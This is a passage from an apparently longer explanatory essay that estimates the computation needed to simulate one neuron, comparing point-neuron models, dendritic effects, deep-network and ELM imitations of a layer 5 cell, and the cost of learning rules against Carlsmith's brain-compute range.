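C is the membrane's capacitance, which determines how much charge it takes to change the voltage. The next three terms are the sodium current, the potassium current and the leak. In each, g is the maximum conductance and E is the voltage at which the current would stop. The variables m, h and n are the fractions of three kinds of gate that are open. A sodium channel conducts only if three m gates and one h gate are open, which gives the factor m³h. A potassium channel needs four open n gates, which gives n⁴. The functions α and β give the rates at which gates open and close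 at each voltage.

If an input raises the voltage, the m gates open quickly, sodium flows in, and the voltage rises further. The h gates then close and the n gates open, potassium flows out, and the voltage falls. The equations produce the spike without a reset rule. The program has to trace the spike's shape, so Izhikevich uses time steps of 0.1 milliseconds. He counts 120 FLOPs per step. Half of these come from the exponentials in the six rate functions, which he counts as ten operations each.

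For the cell with a −65 millivolt resting voltage, 10,000 synapses and one spike per second at each, the costs are as follows.

| Model | Time step | FLOPs per step | Voltage alone, FLOP/s | With synapses at 1 FLOP per spike | With synapses at 100 FLOPs per spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1 ms | 5 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 1.005 million |
| Izhikevich | 1 ms | 13 | 13,000 | 23,000 | 1.013 million |
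| Hodgkin-Huxley | 0.1 ms | 120 | 1.2 million | 1.21 million | 2.2 million |

The Hodgkin-Huxley neuron takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s, which is close to Hall's million instructions only by coincidence. Hall's figure came entirely from the inputs, whereas this one comes from updating four variables 10,000 times a second and would be the same for a neuron with ten inputs. The last column also reaches a million, because its synapses take a lot of computation.

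### How short the time step has to be

Izhikevich's figures have been very influential, but they depend heavily on his choice of time step. Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2020) list three claims from his paper that modellers had widely accepted for more than a decade: that the Hodgkin-Huxley model requires a prohibitive amount of computing, that his own model requires less, and that his model is as efficient as leaky integrate-and-fire. Skocik and Long (2014), in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, dispute the last two. They solved all three models with three numerical methods and worked out how short the time steps had to be for accurate results. Leaky integrate-and-fire needed the least computing, while the Hodgkin-Huxley and Izhikevich models needed about the same amount as each other.

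Part of the reason is visible in Izhikevich's own numbers. By his count, the Hodgkin-Huxley model needs 92 times as much computation as his own, with a factor of nine coming from the arithmetic in each step and a factor of ten from the number of steps. But a one-millisecond step is crude for his model too. In the example above, the voltage jumps from −7 to 123 millivolts in the final step before the program cuts it off, so the spike could have occurred at almost any point in that millisecond. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, his model would need 130,000 FLOP/s. Better numerical methods may also let the Hodgkin-Huxley model take longer steps, which would reduce the difference further.

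Even a leaky integrate-and-fire model can require a lot of computing if its time steps are short. Carlsmith cites Hansel and colleagues (1998), who found that networks of integrate-and-fire neurons sometimes need steps as short as 0.001 milliseconds to synchronise correctly under standard numerical methods. At five operations per step, a million steps per second would require 5 million FLOP/s. The neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith, however, typically uses one-millisecond steps in simulations that recognise digits and continue number sequences. Short steps may matter for reproducing a network's exact behaviour, but much less for performing a task.

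A simulation may also be able to avoid computing at every step. Christiano suggested that a program could collect inputs over a period and then calculate all the resulting output spikes together. Sarpeshkar budgeted 1,200 FLOPs for each spike the neuron sends, enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model for one millisecond. At one spike per second, that reduces the computation from 1.2 million FLOP/s to 1,200 FLOP/s. This reduction assumes that a method requiring less computation can determine when the neuron should spike, which is most of the problem for a neuron with thousands of inputs.

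A program Izhikevich wrote gives a rough check. It simulated 1,000 of his neurons, each connected to all the others, in real time on a 1 GHz desktop computer, so each neuron had at most a million processor cycles per second. The program was in MATLAB, which is slow, and he estimated that a C version could run 20 times faster, which would reduce the maximum to 50,000 cycles. The 13,000 FLOP/s for the voltage is about a quarter of that. The remaining cycles are used for synapses and fetching data, or go unused.

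### How well point neurons predict real spikes

A model that takes little computing is useful only if it fires at the right times. *How good are neuron models* (Gerstner and Naud, 2009) reports on an international competition that tested this. Experimenters used an electrode to inject the same fluctuating current into a living neuron several times. Competitors received the first 38 seconds of data to tune their models, then had to predict the spikes in the next 22 seconds from the current alone. The winning entry correctly predicted 59.6% of the spike times of a pyramidal cell and 81.6% of those of an interneuron, a cell that mostly connects to others nearby.

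Naud and Gerstner (2012), in *Can We Predict Every Spike?*, explain the scoring. A predicted spike counts as a match if it falls within 4 milliseconds of a real one, and the score subtracts the matches that a model firing at random would get:

Γ = (N_match − N_chance) / [½ (1 − N_chance/N_neuron) (N_neuron + N_model)]

N_neuron and N_model are the numbers of real and predicted spikes. Suppose both are 100 over 20 seconds, and 60 spikes match. Random firing would produce about 4 matches, so the score is (60 − 4) / (100 − 4), or 58%. The score barely changes with the window if the window is roughly between 2 and 15 milliseconds.

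No model can be expected to score 100%, because the neuron responds slightly differently each time it receives the same current. Naud and Gerstner therefore divide the model's score by the score they get from comparing the neuron's own responses with each other. On this scale the winner predicted 76.2% of the pyramidal cell's predictable spikes, though elsewhere the chapter gives 71.6%. If 76.2% and the earlier 59.6% describe the same result, the neuron's own responses matched each other only about 78% of the time.

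The ordinary leaky integrate-and-fire neuron reached no more than 38% on this task. The winning model added a moving threshold, which jumps up after each spike and then decays with time constants of 10, 50 and 200 milliseconds. The three decaying terms add about six operations per millisecond, so the winning model would need around 11,000 FLOP/s, not counting its synapses. It was twice as accurate as the plain model with about 6,000 more FLOP/s, and it still needed only a hundredth of the computation of Hodgkin-Huxley.

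More biological detail did not help much. One notable entry, based on a detailed biophysical model, arrived after the deadline and would have come third. Such models are hard to tune, so poor settings may partly explain the result. But *Complexity and performance in simple neuron models*, which compared integrate-and-fire variants, also found that beyond a certain complexity they all did equally well, within statistical error. Naud and Gerstner reviewed other such tests in *The Performance (and Limits) of Simple Neuron Models*. According to Carlsmith, they report that the models predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes for pyramidal cells and 60% to 100% for fast-firing interneurons.

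#### What the electrode skips

All these tests simplify the task by injecting a current into the cell body in place of the combined effect of thousands of synapses, so the model doesn't have to compute how those inputs combine. In a real neuron, the inputs arrive all over the dendrites, which may change them before they reach the cell body. A model can therefore predict nearly every spike from the injected current and still be badly wrong about which patterns of input make the neuron fire. The results are good evidence that turning current into spikes takes little computing, but they are weak evidence of how much computing it takes to turn inputs into current.

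One part of the competition also injected current through a second electrode, in a dendrite 600 to 700 micrometres from the cell body. A threshold model with two extra equations for the dendrite did best, predicting 83.8% of the predictable spikes. That is encouraging, but the experiment delivered input at only two points, rather than through 10,000 synapses. Gerstner and Naud themselves say that some interactions between signals in the dendrites are beyond the scope of threshold models.

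Another part used a neuron in a living brain, in the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. The best model predicted 90.5% of its spikes. This neuron's input came through real synapses, so the test included whatever the dendrites did. But the neuron was an easy case because cells in this region depend heavily on one input. Modellers can predict much of their activity from a single cell in the retina, at least when the stimulus covers only a small part of the visual field.

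It is also unclear how accurate a model has to be, because for most neurons nobody knows what the spikes are for. A rare exception is a circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives, which produces the rhythms that drive the stomach muscles. Eve Marder and her collaborators reproduced these rhythms with single-point neurons of the Hodgkin-Huxley type. Carlsmith also cites Prinz and colleagues (2004), who simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit and found that very different settings could give nearly the same rhythm. This suggests that producing the rhythm does not depend on getting each cell exactly right. However, Marder cautioned that most models fail to reproduce the smooth transitions from one rhythm to another.

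### Exact spike times or rates

The required accuracy depends partly on how neurons encode information, which neuroscientists have long disputed. Some think a neuron conveys information only through its firing rate over a window of perhaps 100 milliseconds, while others think the exact time of each spike also carries information.

There is good evidence of precise spike timing in some parts of the nervous system. Spike times in the skin's touch sensors carry information about the strength and direction of a force, and barn owls locate sounds with timing at or below a millisecond. Other evidence favours firing rates. A neuron's response to the same stimulus varies from one trial to the next, and some brain implants read out intended movements from spike counts in windows of 20 or 100 milliseconds. When Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman changed a single spike in a large simulated network in 2007,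 the whole pattern of firing changed within half a second. Real brains keep working despite noise that shifts spike times, so they seem unlikely to depend on the exact time of every spike.

The argument from variable responses is weaker than it looks. Romain Brette (2015) points out that a neuron's response may vary because its own state or its other inputs have changed, and an experimenter who cannot see those inputs will mistake the variation for noise. Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many contexts, but not all.

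Simulating a neuron's firing rate instead of its individual spikes would not necessarily take less computation. An artificial unit with 10,000 inputs needs about 20,000 operations per update. If it updates every 10 milliseconds, it uses 2 million FLOP/s, twice Hall's figure and far more than the 15,000 FLOP/s for a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron whose inputs fire once a second. A neuron that fires once a second cannot convey a rate within a tenth of a second, about the time a person takes to recognise an image. A fast rate code therefore has to average over many neurons, and a single artificial unit might save computation by replacing the whole group. If the exact spike times matter, each neuron needs its own simulation.

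### The range for one neuron

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is plausibly enough to match the brain's performance on tasks. He rounds the number of neurons to 10¹¹, so the range for each neuron is

10¹³ ÷ 10¹¹ = 100 FLOP/s, to 10¹⁷ ÷ 10¹¹ = 1,000,000 FLOP/s

He estimates each end of the range in two ways. The low end, 100 FLOPs per second, assumes either that 100 spikes arrive per second at one FLOP each or that the neuron makes one very simple decision every 10 milliseconds. The high end, about 1 million FLOPs per second, assumes either that 10,000 spikes arrive per second at 100 FLOPs each or that the neuron is simulated with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. Adding the two high estimates gives about 2 million FLOPs per second, but he works in powers of ten and ignores such differences. The range also allows for learning.

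If one instruction does the work of one FLOP, Hall's 1 MIPS is at the very top of the range. If a FLOP takes ten instructions, 1 MIPS equals 100,000 FLOP/s. That is still ten times the 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron implied by Carlsmith's median estimate of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. Hall's figure is therefore generous for a point neuron, unless the synapses take a lot of computation or the voltage needs very short time steps.

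Carlsmith thinks Hodgkin-Huxley is more than the brain's tasks require, partly because simpler models predict spikes fairly well and several of the experts he consulted agreed. Others were less willing to commit or leaned towards higher estimates, and many said that opinions depend partly on gut feeling and the tradition in which a scientist trained. Carlsmith thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much compute it takes to model when a neuron fires.

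## What branching dendrites add

A point neuron model ignores what happens to inputs as they travel along the dendrites. If dendrites only weakened distant inputs, the model could account for this by giving those inputs smaller weights. Smaller weights are not enough if an input's effect depends on which other inputs are active, how near they are, and the order in which they arrive.

### How a branch combines its inputs

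Different parts of a dendritic tree can have different voltages at the same time. An arriving spike raises the voltage of a thin branch much more than that of the cell body, and channels in the branch respond to the local voltage. If they let in enough positive ions, the branch produces its own spike.

These local spikes come in several kinds. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* (Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel, 2023) contrasts fast sodium spikes with slow ones that depend on NMDA receptors. A sodium spike starts only if many inputs reach a short stretch of dendrite within a few milliseconds, and it often dies out before it gets far. NMDA spikes last longer, and the inputs that trigger them can be less closely timed. The large pyramidal cells in layer 5 of the cortex also produce long calcium spikes high up on their main dendrite.

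An NMDA receptor passes current only when two things coincide: transmitter has bound to it, and the local voltage has already risen. At the resting voltage, magnesium ions plug the channel. The usual formula for the unplugged fraction is

B(V) = 1 / (1 + k e^(−γV))

V is the local voltage, k depends on the magnesium concentration, and γ sets how steeply the fraction rises. *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) uses γ = 0.08 per millivolt, so a rise of 20 millivolts multiplies the odds that a channel is unplugged by e^1.6, or about five. If 1% of the channels are unplugged at rest, about 5% are after a rise of 20 millivolts and 20% after a rise of 40. The extra current raises the voltage further, which unplugs more channels, and this feedback can grow into a spike. The current also fades slowly, with a time constant of 70 milliseconds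 in the paper's simulation, compared with 3 for AMPA receptors, the fast type that doesn't depend on voltage.

This feedback makes the location of inputs matter. Suppose a branch responds weakly to fewer than ten active synapses and strongly to more. Twenty active synapses on one branch will set off a local spike, but two on each of ten branches will not. A point neuron with equal weights would respond identically to both patterns. Experimenters found a similar effect when they stimulated pairs of sites on the thin dendrites of rat cortical cells. The combined response to nearby inputs on one branch followed an S-shaped curve, first growing faster than the sum of the separate responses and then leveling off, while responses to inputs on different branches added linearly.

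The order in which synapses activate can also affect a neuron's response. Beniaguev and his co-authors looked at nine synapses along one branch of a simulated mouse cell, where the response at the cell body depends on whether activation runs towards the cell body or away from it. An artificial network with only four hidden units (units between its input and output) learned to predict the peak voltage for any order of activation, with a correlation of 0.99.

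#### Exclusive-or in a human dendrite

Some human dendrites can compute exclusive-or, which no single threshold unit can. Exclusive-or is the rule "respond if exactly one of two inputs is active". A unit with a positive threshold θ and weights w₁ and w₂ responds to each input alone only if w₁ ≥ θ and w₂ ≥ θ. But then w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ > θ, so it also responds to both together.

In slices of human cortex, Gidon and colleagues (2020) discovered calcium-based spikes in the dendrites that are largest when the input is just strong enough to trigger them and shrink when the input is stronger, so one input alone sets off a large spike and two together set off a small one. A 2023 review, *Dendrites and Efficiency*, points out that researchers had thought tasks like this, which require responding to either input alone but not to both, needed a network with several layers.

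The discovery shows that a single neuron can do more than the textbook unit, but simulating the difference takes only a few extra operations per branch. Three threshold units in two layers can compute exclusive-or, and a program that already checks whether a branch has reached its threshold needs only one more comparison to check whether the input is too strong.

### A neuron as a two-layer network

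If each branch applies its own non-linear function, the whole cell resembles a small network:

y = g( v₁ f(s₁) + v₂ f(s₂) + … + v_K f(s_K) )

Here s₁ is the weighted sum of the inputs on branch 1, f is the S-shaped response of a branch, v₁ is the influence of branch 1 on the cell body, K is the number of branches, and g turns the total into a firing rate. A point neuron is the special case in which f returns its input unchanged.

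Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, tested how well a two-layer network could predict the firing rate of a detailed compartmental model of a hippocampal pyramidal cell. They activated dozens of the model's synapses at high frequency in different arrangements and recorded how fast it fired. The two-layer network, whose first layer represented the cell's several dozen long, thin end branches, explained 94% of the variance in firing rate. A one-layer network, which treats the cell as a point neuron, explained 82%. Including the branches therefore improves the prediction, but a point neuron already captures most of the response, at least when the goal is to predict the average firing rate rather than the timing of each spike.

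#### What the extra layer costs

The shape of the tree limits how much computing the branches can add. Take a neuron with 1,000 inputs, and allow one FLOP to add each input and 10 FLOPs for a non-linear function. A point neuron needs

1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOPs

to process all its inputs once. With ten branches of 100 inputs each, the cell needs 1,000 additions for the inputs, 10 × 10 FLOPs for the branch functions, 10 additions to combine the branches and 10 FLOPs for the final function:

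1,000 + 100 + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOPs

That is 11% more. Even the most elaborate tree would have only 999 junctions, the number needed to merge 1,000 inputs two at a time. A non-linear function at every junction would bring the total to about 11,000 FLOPs, 11 times the point neuron's.

This argument depends on the program processing every input each time it evaluates the branches. In most simulations, each synapse receives an input at only a small fraction of the time steps. If each of the 1,000 synapses receives one spike per second and the time step is one millisecond, the point neuron needs 1,000 additions per second for its inputs and 10 × 1,000 FLOPs per second for its function, a total of 11,000 FLOP/s. The cell with ten branches needs the same 1,000 additions per second, plus 120 FLOPs at every step for its branches and final function, a total of 121,000 FLOP/s. The branches therefore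 increase the computation elevenfold instead of by 11%. With a function at all 999 junctions, the total would be about 11 million FLOP/s, or 1,000 times the point neuron's.

More realistic numbers fall in between. On these assumptions, a cell with 50 branches and 10,000 synapses at 1 Hz would need about 570,000 FLOP/s, a little over half of Hall's figure.

The program can also simulate NMDA receptors without tracking every synapse separately. A single running total for the whole cell doesn't work, because each branch has its own voltage. But all the synapses on one small piece of dendrite share a voltage, so the program can keep one total for that piece and multiply it by B(V) once per step. The computation needed to update the cell then grows with the number of pieces, not the number of synapses.

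### A deep network that imitates one cell

The best-known evidence for much higher figures comes from Beniaguev, Segev and London, who studied how large an artificial network must be to predict every spike of a realistic neuron to the millisecond.

The neuron was itself a simulation, a compartmental model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from a rat. It had 639 pieces of dendrite and 12 types of ion channel. Each piece received one excitatory and one inhibitory input, for 1,278 inputs in total. Random spikes arrived at these inputs at rates that varied over periods of 10 milliseconds to a second. At its busiest, the input was equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses at 1 Hz and 2,000 inhibitory ones at 4 Hz, or 16,000 spikes per second. The cell fired about once a second on average.

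For each millisecond, the network had to predict the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell fired, given only the spikes that had arrived so far. The team first tested this on an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses, and a network with a single hidden unit was enough. For the layer 5 cell, they tried many ordinary wide and deep networks, but none fit well. A temporal convolutional network with seven layers and 128 filters, or channels, per layer did fit well. In this type of network, each layer applies the same filters at every millisecond to the recent activity of the layer below.

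The network explained 94.6% of the variance in the voltage, with a typical error of 0.71 millivolts. Its AUC for spikes was 0.9911. AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

An AUC of 0.99 can still mean many false alarms, because there were 999 milliseconds without a spike for every one with a spike. The team set the network's threshold so that it raised a false alarm in 0.2% of the empty milliseconds, or two a second for a cell that fires once a second. Some of these are near misses, because a prediction one millisecond early counts as both a false alarm and a missed spike. The team therefore also compared the timing of the predicted and actual spike trains directly. Kim and colleagues later found a more serious problem in their own simulations,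 where a measure of this kind did not show whether a prediction took account of dendritic sodium spikes, although those spikes clearly affected when the cell fired.

#### Removing the NMDA currents

To find out where the complexity came from, Beniaguev and his co-authors removed the NMDA currents from the simulated cell, leaving only AMPA receptors at the excitatory synapses. They increased the input so that the cell still fired about once a second. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units reached an AUC of 0.9913 and explained 95.0% of the variance in the voltage. With the NMDA currents present, a network of that size had reached an AUC of only 0.9769.

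Most of the need for depth therefore came from one type of receptor. Some complexity remained, because the single hidden unit that had imitated the integrate-and-fire neuron still could not imitate this cell. The learned weights also suggest that NMDA currents help inputs on the tuft of branches at the far end of the main dendrite influence the cell's output. Without these currents, the network gave those inputs almost no weight, even though the cell could still produce calcium spikes there.

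#### The cost of the seven layers

The full network has about 10 million adjustable weights, by the count in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* by Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023). If it uses each weight once per millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition, it needs

10⁷ weights × 2 FLOPs × 1,000 steps per second = 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s

This is 20,000 times Hall's figure, if one instruction is equivalent to one FLOP. With 86 billion such neurons, a brain would need 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain's abilities requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

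A program could run the same network with much less arithmetic by skipping silent inputs. The first layer takes spikes as input, and most input lines are silent in any given millisecond. If that layer covers 50 milliseconds of input, it has 1,278 × 128 × 50, or about 8 million, of the network's 10 million weights. Skipping the silent inputs would avoid nearly all of the first layer's arithmetic, and the whole network would then need about 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s.

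The network may not need less arithmetic than the simulation it imitates. If each of the 639 pieces took as much computation as a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, the simulation would need about 770 million FLOP/s. Including 12 types of channel instead of two would raise that to a few billion, and finer time steps would raise it further. Beniaguev and his co-authors report that their network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the simulation. This is possible even if the network does as much arithmetic, because a graphics processor can compute many milliseconds of a convolutional network's output at once, whereas a simulation of a cell has to finish one time step before it starts the next.

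### Is one neuron worth 1,000 artificial ones?

Seven layers of 128 channels make 896 units, and this number became the popular summary of the study. *In the Spotlight*, a page by ELSC, the research centre where Beniaguev and his co-authors work, reports that simulating one cortical neuron took around 600 to 900 artificial point neurons. St Jules (2021) rounded this to 1,000 in the forum post *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons* and concluded that people had probably underestimated the computing power of animal brains relative to artificial networks. The magazine Nautilus also used the result in *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power*.

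The number of units is a poor measure of how much computation this network does. It has 10 million weights, or about 11,000 per unit on average, so it needs as much computation as 1,000 very large artificial neurons. The number of units also depends on which networks the researchers tried. The journal version of the study, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives five to eight layers instead of seven.

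Beniaguev and his co-authors stated that their network's 10 million weights are only an upper bound on the number needed to imitate this cell to this accuracy. They had tried only two general designs, and training may have failed to find a much smaller network that would do as well.

Even if imitating a neuron takes a network of 1,000 units, the neuron cannot necessarily do everything such a network can. Training an artificial network can change all of its weights. In the network that imitates the neuron, according to Beniaguev and his co-authors, learning at synapses corresponds to changing only the first layer, while the weights of the deeper layers stay fixed because they describe how this particular cell responds. A neuron can therefore compute only a small part of what a freely trained network of the same size could. Its fixed responses might still be useful, and the team proposed testing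 whether a simulated cell could learn to classify handwritten digits.

It is also uncertain how well the simulated cell represents real neurons. Its channels and synapses are best reconstructions, and a real cell may have mechanisms the model lacks. Random input may have forced the network to learn responses to patterns that never occur in a brain. But random input spread evenly over the dendritic tree rarely activates a tight cluster of synapses, so it might also make the cell look simpler than it is. Layer 5 pyramidal cells like this one are among the largest in the cortex, and most of the brain's neurons lie outside the cortex and seem to have far fewer inputs. Multiplying this cell's computation by the brain's 86 billion neurons therefore almost certainly overestimates the total.

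### A smaller imitation of the same cell

Beniaguev and his co-authors published their data so that others could look for smaller models, and Spieler, Rahaman and their colleagues found one. A convolutional network has no memory, so every millisecond it has to recompute the cell's state from recent spikes. Their model, the Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron, stores a state and updates it, as a cell does.

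In the most compact version, the program first sums the inputs on each of 45 artificial branches, where the effect of each spike fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. A small network with one hidden layer takes the 45 sums together with 20 stored numbers, the memory units, and proposes a change Δm to each memory unit m. The update is

m ← κm + λ(1 − κ)Δm, with κ = e^(−Δt/τ)

Δt is the time step, τ sets how long the unit retains its value, and λ controls how quickly that value can change. With a step of 1 millisecond, τ = 25 milliseconds and λ = 10, the unit keeps 96% of its old value and adds 0.39 times the proposed change. The predicted voltage and spikes are weighted sums of the memory units.

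This version has 8,104 parameters, or adjustable numbers, and is more accurate than the network with 10 million. A variant with 15 memory units and 5,329 parameters is also more accurate than that network. The table shows how much computation each model needs, assuming one multiplication and one addition per parameter per millisecond.

| Model fitted to the layer 5 cell | Parameters | AUC for spikes | FLOP/s |
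|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.912 | 2.6 million |
| ELM with branches, 15 memory units | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 11 million |
| ELM with branches, 20 memory units | 8,104 | about 0.992 | 16 million |
| ELM without branches | 53,000 | at least 0.991 | 106 million |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | at least 0.991 | 532 million |
| Seven-layer convolutional network | about 10 million | 0.991 | 20 billion |

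The ELM neuron with 8,104 parameters does the same job as the seven-layer network with less than a thousandth of the arithmetic. It needs 16 times Hall's figure, compared with 20,000 times for the seven-layer network. Most of the neuron's apparent complexity came from a mismatch between the neuron and the type of network the first team used to imitate it.

Skipping silent inputs reduces the computation further. The version with 8,104 parameters has 4,500 input weights, 100 for each branch. If the program keeps one running total per branch, it uses an input weight only when a spike arrives. Even at 16,000 spikes per second, processing the inputs takes only about 100,000 FLOP/s. The remaining 3,604 parameters still need updating every millisecond, which takes 7.2 million FLOP/s. The total for the smaller variant is about 5 million FLOP/s.

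How much the dendrites add therefore depends on how the program handles time, as in the tree argument. If it uses every weight at every step, the smaller ELM neuron needs about four times as much computing as the integrate-and-fire neuron. If it skips silent inputs, the integrate-and-fire neuron needs about 21,000 FLOP/s and the ELM neuron needs over 200 times as much. Almost all the extra computing goes into updating the cell's internal state, which changes whether or not spikes arrive.

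A brain of 86 billion neurons at 7.3 million FLOP/s each would need about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, six times the top of Carlsmith's range. If only the 16 billion neurons of the cortex need this much computation and the rest need little, the total is 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, close to the top of the range. Both totals are still upper bounds, because someone may find a smaller model and the brain may not need its neurons to be this exact.

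In the search for a small model, accurate prediction took between 10 and 20 memory units, whereas the Izhikevich model has two variables and Hodgkin-Huxley has four. The most useful memory times were around 25 milliseconds, similar to the time over which a cortical cell's voltage leaks away. Removing the hidden layer made the predictions much worse, so a weighted sum of the branches was not enough. But within each branch a plain sum worked well, and adding a non-linear function to each branch's output made the results slightly worse. This fits poorly with the view that every branch is a subunit with an S-shaped response. Under this random input, the important interactions may be between branches, or the small network may handle interactions both within and between them.

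The compact model succeeds partly because it uses the neuron's anatomy. Neighbouring inputs in the data usually connected to neighbouring places on the same dendrite, and the model grouped them accordingly. When Spieler and colleagues broke this arrangement, accuracy fell. They also caution that the model does not explain the mechanisms inside the cell, and that the number of parameters it needs depends on what counts as a good enough fit.

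### Dendrites with more natural input

Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018) lacked complete recordings of a neuron's inputs, so in *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions* they adjusted the inputs to a detailed model of a mouse visual cell until the voltages in its dendrites resembled recordings from living mice. They then looked for the simplest formula that predicted the voltage at the cell body from the inputs.

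The program could predict more than 90% of the response by adding up all the inputs, each with its own time course, and passing the total through a single S-shaped curve for the whole cell. Adding layers of local subunits improved the prediction only a little, about as much as splitting every input into a fast and a slow channel, each with its own curve. Two other types of cell gave similar results.

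They also showed why laboratory experiments can exaggerate the role of dendrites. In a typical experiment, a researcher activates up to 40 neighbouring synapses one millisecond apart and compares the response with the sum of the separate responses. By that test, versions of the model cell with different proportions of NMDA receptors behaved very differently, some responding more strongly than the sum and others more weakly. But when the team gave the same versions hundreds of fluctuating inputs, as in a living brain, their voltages rose and fell almost together. Conversely, two versions that differed only in how their NMDA receptors weakened with repeated use looked identical in the test but behaved differently under natural input.

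But a model that predicts 90% of the variance in a cell's voltage can still miss many of its spikes, because the cell fires only at the highest voltages. Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel found this problem in a simulated hippocampal cell. They gave it 2,000 excitatory and 200 inhibitory inputs, which imitated the signals it would receive as an animal ran round a circular track, and placed 240 of the excitatory inputs in clusters on particular branches. A simple two-layer model predicted 96% of the variance in the voltage, but its errors were largest near the firing threshold.

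The errors came from dendritic sodium spikes. Such a spike is only a small bump in the voltage by the time it reaches the cell body, but it strongly influences when the cell fires. The team separated the contribution of the dendritic sodium channels from the rest of the voltage. One subunit with one fixed curve was nearly enough to model the rest. For the sodium part, a model with fixed curves explained less than half as much as one whose subunits had their own dynamics, which let them produce a brief pulse and then stop. The sodium part also needed several subunits, matched to the clusters of synapses.

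This makes the single-curve result less reassuring, though it does not imply a figure near 20 billion FLOP/s. The simulated cell had between 4 and 12 clusters. If each required a subunit as complex as an Izhikevich neuron, 12 subunits would add 156,000 FLOP/s at a step of one millisecond, or 1.6 million at a step of 0.1 milliseconds. The shorter step is probably more appropriate, since sodium spikes depend on inputs arriving within a few milliseconds of each other.

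Researchers still dispute how often living brains use these local spikes. Kerlin, Mohar and colleagues (2019), in *Functional clustering of dendritic activity during decision-making*, imaged calcium in the dendrites of mice making decisions based on touch. Most of the signals coincided with events across the whole cell, which suggests that branches seldom act alone. But task-related signals differed between branches, and within a branch they clustered over distances of about 10 micrometres. *The dendritic engram*, a 2023 review, also reports that most calcium imaging studies find the activity of dendrites and cell bodies highly correlated during behaviour. Little can be learned about sodium spikes from this evidence. The mouse study took one image every 67 milliseconds, far too slow to time them.

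### Artificial networks with dendritic units

If dendrites are useful for computing, artificial units that imitate them might outperform ordinary ones. In an early example from the company Numenta, *A cortical model for learning complex temporal structure in sensory streams* (Ahmad, Cui and Hawkins, 2017) gave each unit several zones of dendrite. Inputs near the cell body could make the unit fire, while patterns on distant branches acted as predictions that prepared it to fire. On practical sequence-prediction tasks, the network was about as accurate as an LSTM. The paper also reported advantages in continuous learning and fault tolerance.

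Spieler and his colleagues also trained their ELM neuron on tasks unrelated to imitating a cell. In one, the input was two spoken digits, encoded as spikes on 700 channels, and the correct output was their sum. The ELM neuron consistently did better than an LSTM with five times as many parameters, especially when the spikes were divided into fine time steps. A version with branches did nearly as well with 67,000 parameters. A 51,000-parameter network of 500 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons never performed well, and its training became unstable on long sequences.

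In a harder task, Pathfinder-X, a network sees a picture of 128 by 128 dots one dot at a time and must decide whether a path connects two marked points. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. One ELM neuron with about 100,000 parameters reached 77%, while a standard transformer, the type of network behind current language models, failed to learn the task in the tests that Spieler and his colleagues cite. Multi-layer networks designed for very long sequences reached 88% and 98%, with about six times as many parameters as the ELM neuron.

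These results show that slow internal memory and non-linear mixing of inputs can be useful in a machine, but they are weaker evidence about what a biological neuron can do. The model had 150 memory units for Pathfinder-X, whereas 20 were enough to imitate the rat cell. It learned by backpropagation through time, which calculates how every weight at every past moment contributed to the final error. Neuroscientists do not consider this method biologically plausible. Spieler and his colleagues warn against drawing direct conclusions from these tasks about what a single cortical neuron can learn.

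## Learning and signals other than spikes

All the compute estimates so far leave out signals that bypass synapses, and they assume that synaptic weights stay fixed, although some weights change within a fraction of a second. Carlsmith points out that tying your shoes takes little learning once you know how, and that many tasks end before the slower changes have any effect. But brains can also learn new skills, so an estimate for everything brains do has to include learning.

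### Changing a weight when a spike arrives

In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse gets stronger if its input arrives shortly before the receiving cell fires, and weaker if it arrives shortly after. The rule therefore favours inputs that may have helped to cause the spike. A program can apply it with two fading traces:

when a spike arrives at synapse *i*: wᵢ ← wᵢ − y
when the cell fires: wᵢ ← wᵢ + xᵢ, for every synapse

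The trace xᵢ jumps each time the sending cell fires, and y jumps each time the receiving cell fires. If both decay with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, an input that arrives 10 milliseconds before the receiving cell fires gets 61% of the largest possible increase, and one that arrives 60 milliseconds before gets 5%.

Learning from spike timing takes little computing because a neuron needs only two traces, one as a sender and one as a receiver, however many synapses it has (if we ignore differences in travel time along the axon). Each trace needs one multiplication per millisecond to decay, so the two take 2,000 FLOP/s. If the neuron has 10,000 synapses and every cell fires once a second, the program also does 10,000 subtractions and 10,000 additions per second. The total is 22,000 FLOP/s, compared with 10,000 for passing the spikes on at one FLOP each.

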